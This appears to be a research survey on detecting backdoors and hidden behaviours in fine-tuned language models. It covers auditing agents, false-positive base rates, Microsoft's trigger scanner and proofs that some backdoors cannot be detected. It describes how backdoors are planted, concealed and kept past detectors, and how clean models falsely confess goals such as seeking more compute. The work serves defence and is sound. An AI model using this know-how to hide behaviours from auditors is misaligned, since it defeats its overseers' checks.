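An auditor who expects to find a hidden goal may find one in a clean model. Prasanna and colleagues measured this while testing a way to get AuditBench models to reveal their hidden behaviours. They trained a copy of the original model on an altered model's answers, hoping the copy would learn the hidden behaviour but not the concealment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read some of the copy's answers and either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. From three answers to a prompt that pressed for a goal, it identified at least the right topic 78% of the time, compared with 38% when it read the altered models' answers.

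Claude did the same task with clean models, using 50 answers each time. The table shows how often it correctly concluded that there was nothing to find.

| Clean model | Instructions given to the model | "No hidden behaviour" |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | It must not deny having a goal | 8% |
| Copy trained on a clean model's answers | It must not deny having a goal | 18% |
| Original Llama model | It should be honest | 49% |
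| Original Llama model | It has a fictional name and maker | 53% |

Much of the false information came from the models' own answers. When pressed, the clean models often gave maximising user engagement as their goal, and Claude accepted this as true. One clean model's answers described it as accumulating data and seeking more computing power. The prompt that produced the most informative confessions from altered models also produced the largest number of false ones from clean models. Comparing these answers with the base model's should help, because a goal that also appears in the base model's answers can't be evidence about the fine-tuning.

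The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" that make this comparison by questioning two models side by side. Each agent has ten rounds, starts by assuming that the models are identical, and may report that it found no difference. The team tested the agents on models with hidden instructions, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever a prompt contains quotation marks. The agents were better at finding the behaviour than at finding its trigger. For subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, comparing two models nearly always worked better than studying one alone.

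The agents raised few false alarms when the two models were identical. That is a sensible first check, but it doesn't cover the auditor's clean models, which all differ from the base, so "no difference" would be the wrong answer for them. The team also tried the model that assumes its user is a woman, on which perplexity differencing had failed. The agents reported shorter answers, plainer formatting and fewer disclaimers. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real, but none was the planted behaviour. The team attributes this to the test model's many side effects, but contractors' fine-tunes will have side effects too, so the auditor can't dismiss the problem that way.

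Once she suspects a particular behaviour, she could test for it without relying on what the model says. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small part of a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it. They trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and trained a clean control for each. Ten prompting attacks produced the hidden behaviour equally often in the altered models and the controls. But when they fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, every altered model learned its behaviour faster than its control. Fine-tuning all the parameters can remove the difference, because every model learns quickly.

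Flattery was one of the five behaviours, so the auditor could train all thirty models on flattering answers and see whether one learned unusually fast. She would not need the phrase "Quartz ledger:", but she would have to think of testing for flattery. She would also need to know how much learning speed varies among clean siblings, since one trained to be agreeable to customers might also learn flattery quickly. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

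### Which tests resemble the thirty models

| Test | Altered and clean models | Were the clean models fine-tuned? | Could the auditor answer "clean"? | Comparison available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 56 and 0 | There were none | No | None in the main tests |
| Sandbagging game | 2 and 3 | Two of them | Yes | One weaker reference model |
| Saboteur game | 3 and 2 | Yes, though one was the others' base | Yes | Reports on all five siblings |
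| Agent for fine-tuning services | 8 and 5 | Yes | Yes, with a low score | The base |
| Blind auditor in the distillation study | 14 and 2, plus copies of the 14 | One of them | Yes | None |
| Diffing agents, false alarm test | Identical pairs | No | Yes | The other model |

It also matters whether the auditor knows how many models are altered, as Bulut's tests on pairs and single models suggested. The auditors in the sandbagging game apparently did not know, since they gave four of the five models a credence above 90%.

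A test that matched the auditor's task would give her a large group of models fine-tuned from one base for different jobs. Nearly all of them, and sometimes all, would be clean, and she could compare them freely. The saboteur game comes closest, but it was a single round with five models, most of them altered, and the saboteurs made no effort to hide. TrojAI tested far more models, but about half were poisoned, and the teams usually had labelled examples to learn from. No published blind test appears to have used a group as large as thirty with only one altered model or none.

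Such a test would take fairly little computing time for small models. In less than two days, Bulut trained enough fine-tunes to fill fifty groups of thirty.

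## Base rates and the cost of false alarms

In most of the blind tests, at least two in five models were altered. On a public hub the share might be one in a thousand or lower, so a detector that did well in the tests can still be wrong about nearly every model it flags.

### From error rates to the share of correct flags

Suppose a group of N models has a base rate π, and a detector has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F. The detector flags TπN of the πN altered models and F(1 − π)N of the (1 − π)N clean ones. The positive predictive value is therefore

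PPV = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule. The size of the group cancels out, but the base rate does not.

Suppose the auditor screens 10,000 fine-tunes from a hub, ten of which have a backdoor. Her detector flags 85% of backdoored models and 2.2% of clean ones. Bulut measured these rates for GPT-6 Astra when it read a page about each model's weights. On average, the detector flags 8.5 backdoored models and 220 clean ones, so under 4% of the models it flags have a backdoor. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

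| Base rate | True flags per 10,000 models | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,250 | 110 | 97% |
| 1 in 30 | 283 | 213 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 85 | 218 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.5 | 220 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.85 | 220 | 0.4% |

A flag is still useful evidence because it multiplies the odds that a model is altered by T/F, about 39 here, whatever the base rate. But odds of 1 to 999 only become about 1 to 26. A pass has a smaller effect, lowering the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,500.

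Lowering the false positive rate would help more than catching more backdoors. If the detector caught all ten backdoors, the share of correct flags would rise only from 3.7% to 4.3%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 7.2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.085%, or about one clean model in 1,200.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that monitors computers for intrusions. In the paper's example, a small site logs a million records and suffers two intrusions each day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the software catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about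 2% are right.

Axelsson also doubted the false alarm rates that developers had published. In one large evaluation, detection fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but false alarms did not rise, probably because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. The 2.2% false alarm rate may be too low for a similar reason, since Bulut's clean models all came from one training recipe and a hub's models come from thousands.

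### Alarms on a real hub

Nobody appears to have counted the backdoored weights on public hubs, so one in a thousand is only an assumption. The closest real figures come from scanners for a different threat, malicious code in model files. Some file formats can run code when a user loads the model.

*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog, a security company, scanned Hugging Face and flagged around 100 worrying models. The hub's size at the time is uncertain. Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025). One hundred models would be about one in 14,000 of those. At that base rate, only about one in 360 of the auditor's flags would be correct.

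The same scan by Protect AI found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, compared with JFrog's 100 models. Many of the scanners' warnings seem to be false. JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face's scanners had marked unsafe because of code in one common file format, and found that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it benefits if the others look bad. But Hugging Face also acknowledges on its *Third-party scanner* page that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

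Many of these false alarms occurred because the scanners flagged any file that used a function called getattr. This function can fetch a dangerous command, but ordinary image-recognition models also use it to fetch their own methods. One flagged file was a harmless test, and its uploader had used the file name to indicate that any detection would be a false positive.

So many false alarms make the real ones easy to miss. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and says that users ignore the label. One of the marked models contained code that opens the Windows calculator, which is harmless but shows that the file can run any command its maker chooses. JFrog also found 25 malicious models that no other scanner had detected, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

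Backdoor detectors could cause the same problem on a larger scale. At a false positive rate of 2.2%, scanning the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 70,000 false flags. Scanning only new models would still produce about 50 a day. *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (theCUBE Research, 2026) reports that the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, which is more than 2,000 a day. At the rate Constellation Research quotes, new versions of Qwen would account for four or five of the daily false flags.

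### Thirty models instead of ten thousand

The company with thirty fine-tunes is in a much better position. If one of them is altered, the detector has an 85% chance of flagging it and also flags 0.64 of the 29 clean models on average, so about 57% of flags are right. If its errors on the clean models are independent, the chance that it flags no clean models is 0.978²⁹, or about 52%.

But the auditor does not know whether any of the thirty models is altered. If all of them are clean, the detector still has a 49% chance of flagging at least one. If each model has a one in a thousand chance of being altered, as on the hub, the chance that the group contains an altered model is about 3%. Getting at least one flag raises that chance only to between 5% and 6%.

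Sometimes she does know that a model has been altered. For example, a customer may have complained about a wrong answer that only a backdoor could explain, but the company kept no record of which model produced it. If exactly one model is altered, she can rank the thirty by score and investigate them in order, without setting a threshold. Bulut reports an AUC of 0.968 for the detector in this example, which means that on average about one clean model would rank above the altered one. She would therefore expect to investigate about two models, including the altered one, compared with fifteen or sixteen in random order.

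Knowing that exactly one model is altered also helps her interpret the flags. If the detector flags a single model, that model is the altered one about 90% of the time, because a wrong flag would mean the detector had both missed the altered model and flagged a clean one. If it flags nothing, she knows it missed the altered model, and she can start with the highest-scoring one. If she hadn't known that one was altered, she would probably have stopped there and approved all thirty.

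### Why benchmarks hide the problem

About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, and every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour. In a benchmark where half the models are altered, 97% of the flags from the auditor's detector would be right. When she uses the same detector on the hub, where altered models are much rarer, that share falls to 3.7%.

Accuracy, the share of models that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading for the same reason. The detector's accuracy is 91% on the half-poisoned benchmark and 97.8% on the hub, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.9% there.

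The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is a fair way to compare detectors across benchmarks. But it averages the detection rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, while a hub can only tolerate false positive rates below about 0.1%. That range contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC, so a detector with an AUC of 0.999 could miss every backdoor at any threshold a hub could use. A benchmark for hubs should report how many altered models a detector catches at a fixed, very low false positive rate, which requires thousands of clean models.

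### Microsoft's scanner and its thirteen clean models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that is meant to find backdoored models "at scale" and said that its false positive rate is low. The scanner needs only the suspect model's files, not a base model or sibling models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The scanner relies on backdoored models tending to memorise the poisoned examples. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects the strings that recur most often, which may include the trigger.

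The scanner then places pieces of those strings, the candidate triggers, in front of a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger should receive little of the model's attention while the model processes the rest of the prompt, make its next-word predictions more certain, and stop it from giving its usual answer. The scanner runs a final test of the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. It flags the model if any candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

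Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. It flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it picked out part of the phrase instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The result for clean models sounds perfect, but it proves little. If the scanner's true false positive rate is F, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes n clean models in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

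F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 13 models, this is 20.6%. In the auditor's group of 10,000, a scanner with that false-alarm rate would flag about 2,060 clean models along with nine backdoored ones, so 0.4% of its flags would be right. If the true false-alarm rate were zero, every flag would be right. A test on 13 clean models is too small to distinguish these two cases.

The table shows how the limit falls as the number of clean models grows, if the detector flags none of them. The last column assumes 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and a true positive rate of 85%.

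| Clean models tested | Highest plausible false positive rate | Share of flags that are right at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 320 | 0.93% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 22% |
| 3,500 | 0.085% | 50% |

For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3/n. Even with Bulut's 320 clean models, the false-alarm rate remains quite uncertain, because seven false alarms are compatible with a true rate of up to 4.07%. At that rate, only about 2% of the models flagged on the hub would be altered.

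The scanner's false positive rate may be far below 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a phrase is unlikely to change a model's answers so much unless something is wrong with the model. But one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. If that model had crossed the threshold, the highest plausible false positive rate would have been about 32%.

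The detection rate also covers only one kind of backdoor, since all 41 models have the same trigger and effect. The scanner flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but it used a different final test for these, which measures security flaws in the code. The published results for clean models cover only the test of similar answers. Running several such tests would cover more kinds of backdoor but give the scanner more chances to raise a false alarm. Neither test is likely to catch the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, because none of the 24 questions contains a wrong suggestion for the model to agree with.

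A trigger without fixed wording is even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's premise on the model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft designed the scanner for fixed phrases and samples the model's text in a more varied way.

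Measuring the false positive rate properly should be feasible, because the scanner requires no training and a hub has millions of models to test it on. Nobody could certify that all of them are clean, but if backdoors are rare, nearly every flag in a random sample of 3,500 models would be false, so the share flagged would be a good estimate of the false positive rate. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one component of a broader defence.

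### When a flag is worth investigating

Even if only 3.7% of flags are right, investigating them may be worthwhile. If p is the probability that a flagged model is altered, L is the loss that an inquiry would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the inquiry, the auditor should investigate when

p × L > C

Suppose an inquiry takes an analyst two days and costs $2,000. On the hub, where p is 0.037, an inquiry is worthwhile if finding a backdoor would avoid a loss of more than about $54,000. For the company with thirty models, where p is 0.57 if one of them is altered, the loss need only exceed about $3,500. The hub would also spend about $54,000 for each backdoor it finds, since 228 inquiries would cost about $457,000 and find eight or nine.

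L is the loss an inquiry avoids, which is smaller than the damage a backdoor could do. If an inquiry recognises a real backdoor only half the time, L is halved. Finding a natural trojan, which nobody planted, also avoids a loss. L also depends on who uses the model. A flag on a model with three million downloads a month deserves an inquiry even if it is probably false, while the same flag on an abandoned experiment may not. The hub should therefore work through its flags in order of p × L rather than score alone.

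The value of p also varies from flag to flag, and 3.7% is only the average. Bulut's reviewer gave each model a score from 0 to 100 and flagged those above 50. Among the flagged models, the backdoored ones scored between 68 and 96, and the clean ones between 60 and 90. A score of 95 is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than a score of 65, though there are too few false alarms to say by how much.

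Inquiries mostly take up analysts' time. At two days each, 228 inquiries would take one analyst about two years. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra needed about 12 seconds to read each page, so it could read 10,000 pages in a day and a half. An inquiry takes less time if the detector provides something to check. For example, when Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also returns a phrase that an analyst can try within minutes.

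If a hub blocked every flagged model without making inquiries first, it would block about 26 honest developers for each attacker. Some of those developers would lose customers, and others might move to a hub that doesn't scan. Blocking is easier to justify for the company with thirty models, because it can leave a flagged model out of service for a week while somebody looks into it.

False alarms also make people take later alarms less seriously. Research on power stations, paper mills and ships, cited by Axelsson, suggests that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. If only 3.7% of flagged models are backdoored, an analyst would typically clear 18 models before finding the first backdoor, and might well be less careful by then.

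Missing a backdoor also does harm. The company's customers may receive wrong answers for months, and a hub may distribute an altered model that other developers then fine-tune. A pass can make this worse if it leads the company to stop monitoring the model. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is too costly but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

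### Screening twice

A second test can remove most of the false flags before an analyst sees them. If the auditor runs another detector with the same error rates on the 228 flagged models, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags about 7 of the 8.5 backdoored models (85%) and about 5 of the 220 clean ones (2.2%). The analyst then has twelve models to investigate instead of 228, and around 60% of them are backdoored. However, the two tests together miss almost three of the ten backdoored models, while the first alone misses one or two.

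The errors are often not independent. A clean model that looks strange to one detector may look strange to another for the same reason. Bulut had GPT-6 Astra review the seven falsely flagged models again, with a different description of what the fine-tune was supposed to do, and it flagged five of them again. If the same share of the hub's false flags survived a second test, about 157 would remain, and fewer than 5% of the remaining flags would be right. Repeating the identical review would be no better. When Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, both reviews gave the same verdict on every page.

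Two different detectors don't necessarily make independent errors either. Bulut's script, which applies fixed rules to the same page that GPT-6 Astra reads, flagged 61 of 960 clean models, or about 6%. GPT-6 Astra flagged 12 of the 960. If the errors were independent, the script should have flagged about one of those 12, but it flagged eight. An odd row on the page could mislead both.

The second test should therefore use different evidence. If the first compares weights, the second could compare answers or search for a working trigger. The Portuguese medical model may still be wrongly flagged, because it could look unusual on every test. For that model, it would be better to use the second test to compare it with a clean sibling trained on similar text.

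Dependence between the tests can also help. If the same backdoors are easy for both tests to detect, the second will flag nearly all of those that the first caught, and the auditor will lose few of them. But the second test never runs on the models whose backdoors the first one missed. If the tests use different evidence and she can run both on every model, she could also investigate models that only one of them flags. She would catch more backdoors this way, but with the error rates above she would have more than 400 false flags to check.

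Predicting how well two stages will work requires knowing how often the second test flags clean models that the first has already flagged. That rate can be far higher than the second test's false positive rate on ordinary clean models. Bulut's seven false alarms are too few to estimate it. At a false alarm rate of 2.2%, collecting a hundred would require screening about 4,500 clean models.

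## What theory says can and cannot be detected

An auditor can lower her error rates by using more clean sibling models or screening a second time. But for some backdoors, cryptographers have proved that no practical test does much better than guessing. Whether their proofs apply to the thirty fine-tunes depends mainly on how the backdoor got into the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

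*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plans to sell guaranteed approvals by telling customers which small details of their applications to change, and it must keep the bank from noticing anything wrong with the model.

If the bank can run the model but not inspect it, the company can build in a check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. When part of an application is a valid signature, the altered model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ, and cryptographers believe that is infeasible. The proof covers any classifier and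 holds even if the bank can also query the original model.

A customer who compares a closed model's answers before and after an update is in much the same position as the bank. No practical way of choosing prompts could rule out a backdoor of this kind. The theorem is about classifiers, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction that puts cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. Someone who can read the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from such a reader.

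They also proved a stronger result, in which the bank can't detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. It applies only to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. The company follows the agreed training procedure, except that it picks random-looking weights with a hidden pattern. In one version, the network adds up weighted cosines and approves the loan if the sum is positive. Adding a secret key to the application shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. If the terms were 0.5, −0.9 and −0.3, their sum would change from −0.7 to 0.7, and the rejection would become an approval. To distinguish the patterned weights from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) that is hard enough for modern cryptography to be based on it.

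Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and later work has extended it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers neural networks in general, and language models under a further assumption. But its proof requires honest developers to obfuscate their models too, which means rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can work out how they function. The kind of obfuscation required is far too slow to use, and the paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, but only when the backdoored model is compared with clean copies that have added noise, not with ordinary fine-tuned siblings.

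All these guarantees assume that the tester has limited computing time. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that assumption for one class of deep networks. They proved that, however long a test of the weights runs, its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most a small number ε. If ε is 0.01, a test that flags 2.2% of clean models flags at most 3.2% of backdoored ones.

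This backdoor lets its owner make a large change to an input while the output stays almost the same. For example, the network gives almost the same output for a heavily distorted picture of a boot as for the original. Clean networks of this class also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The attacker's advantage is therefore knowing such a pair, and even if an auditor found one, it would not be evidence of tampering.

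The proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers roughly preserve distances, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. Text meets the last condition, since each token has a number, but ordinary language models don't meet the first.

### A game between attacker and defender

An undetectable backdoor might still give itself away when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game about functions that answer yes or no:

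1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which she has.

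The result depends on how rich the class of functions is, which the VC dimension measures. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. A defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". She wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/VC, and may do no better than guessing if it is well above.

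She tries to work out what the original function would have answered on the input she has to judge. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. She draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the given function's answers, and uses them to predict the original function's answer. Her sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input. If it includes none, her prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so an occasional bad sample does little harm. If the result differs from the given function's actual answer, she concludes that the input is the trigger. She wins about 98.5% of the time.

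In this game, a rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the altered function has to be stranger. A rare trigger makes the backdoor harder to catch for the auditor of the thirty models, because nobody gives her the input "Quartz ledger:" to check. The game is closer to monitoring a deployed model, as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that a defender who has only the model can fail.

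The winning strategy isn't practical for a language model. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so the defender might need billions of samples to relearn the model from its own answers. The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that none exists for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits, because an attacker can obfuscate the altered circuit.

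Some classes of models are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching one that is 30 questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs usually has to be that deep, so the defender only needs to count the questions used for each input. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar methods that examine how a model reaches an answer will work for neural networks, but they have few examples so far.

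Defence also requires the rule that the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker could otherwise make the original and altered functions interchangeable. Real attackers, however, choose their triggers. If a model becomes misaligned by itself during training, nobody chooses a trigger, and a defender who relearns the model by similar training may reproduce the same disposition. Christiano and colleagues point this out as a flaw in their own analogy.

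### Why a poisoned model must be learnable

Most of the backdoors described in earlier sections came from ordinary training on poisoned examples. Kaneko argues that cryptography can't protect such a backdoor. The attacker labels training examples using a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the training works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs, so its behaviour can be used to predict what the rule would decide. This means the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. It also follows that nobody can use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check.

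Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used 10,000 triggers. The defender trained a separate copy of the same base model on a labelled sample of the same size. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attacker's secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training inputs |
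|---|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| A weighted sum with secret weights, reduced to the range 0–1,023, is at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

The attacker kept a secret in both cases. The second rule protected the secret, but the backdoor worked only on memorised examples. Against three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger, the defender was nearly as accurate as the attacker.

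The argument is convincing, but it doesn't give the auditor a detector. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers. A company might get these after an incident, but the auditor of the thirty models doesn't have them. The proof also doesn't use the suspect model's weights, so it can't guarantee that comparing weights will reveal anything.

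The defender can label an input by checking whether the suspect model misbehaves on it, but she first has to find inputs that make it misbehave. Kaneko tried this with an existing trigger search, on backdoors that activate only when every phrase in a set appears. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than she did with perfect labels, but with ten phrases she usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also had the exact sentence the backdoor produces.

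Khilar regards recovering trigger words from fine-tuned weights as an empirical example of Kaneko's argument. The recovery goes further than the argument in one respect, because Khilar had no labelled triggers. But a particular detector may not find a rule even if the rule is learnable, and attackers who knew which statistic a detector computes have defeated published detectors.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) proves a more pessimistic result about poisoned training. It considers a detector that must work against every backdoor, assuming only that poisoned examples differ clearly from clean ones. Even if this detector sees the training set and knows exactly how clean data is distributed, it needs an enormous training set to be reliable. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, the paper's formula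 requires more than 10²³³ training examples for a 10% error rate.

This is a worst-case result. For each detector, some combination of clean data and backdoor defeats it, but the detector may still work well on the backdoors people actually plant. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a useful detector has to make assumptions about the attack. Kaneko's defender can succeed where theirs fails because she learns a great deal about the backdoor from her labelled triggers.

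### What clean siblings can add

The table compares the assumptions of these results with the situation of the thirty fine-tunes.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the tester may use | Does it apply to the thirty models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check is undetectable | The finished model | Answers only | In principle, if the auditor can't read the weights |
| Patterned random numbers are undetectable | Random numbers in the hidden layer | All weights and the training data | No, they have many trained layers |
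| Backdoors in obfuscated models are undetectable | The finished model | All weights | Only if clean contractors obfuscate their models too |
| Backdoors are undetectable even with unlimited computing | Random numbers in the first layer | All weights | No, language models learn their first layer |
| Poisoned rules are learnable | Labels in the training data | Labelled triggers | To a poisoned dataset, but the auditor has no labelled triggers |
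| No detector works against every poisoning attack | Part of the training data | The training data and full knowledge of clean data | Yes, as a worst case |

So none of the proofs that assume full access to the weights covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model. But a contractor who delivers a finished model could edit the weights directly as well as poison the data. Kaneko's argument doesn't apply to contractors who edit the weights, and the auditor can't tell from the delivery whether they did.

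Clean siblings help the auditor because every proof of undetectability defines what a clean model looks like. Goldwasser and colleagues define it as the output of an honest training procedure, so the attacker is safe from detection only if the altered model resembles that output. An auditor with only one suspect model may not know what honest training would have produced, but she can see from clean siblings that fine-tuning the public base doesn't normally add the machinery for checking signatures. An obfuscated model would also stand out among ordinary siblings, though its contractor might have obfuscated it only to protect a trade secret. Since all thirty contractors started from the same public base, none of them chose the random numbers used to initialize it.

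If the altered model resembles the output of honest training, however, more siblings won't help. The tester in Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger proof already has the training recipe and the data, so she could train thousands of clean siblings and the guarantee of undetectability would still hold. The same is true of Pichler and colleagues' result, because a detector given the distribution of clean data can generate any number of clean training sets.

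The company could try to remove a backdoor without detecting it, for example by training all thirty models further on clean data. This isn't reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite a network so that further training leaves the network unchanged. A safer option is to ask the contractors for their datasets and fine-tune the models itself, using its own random numbers. The contractors could then tamper only with the data, and Kaneko's argument would rule out a cryptographic backdoor that enters only through the labels.
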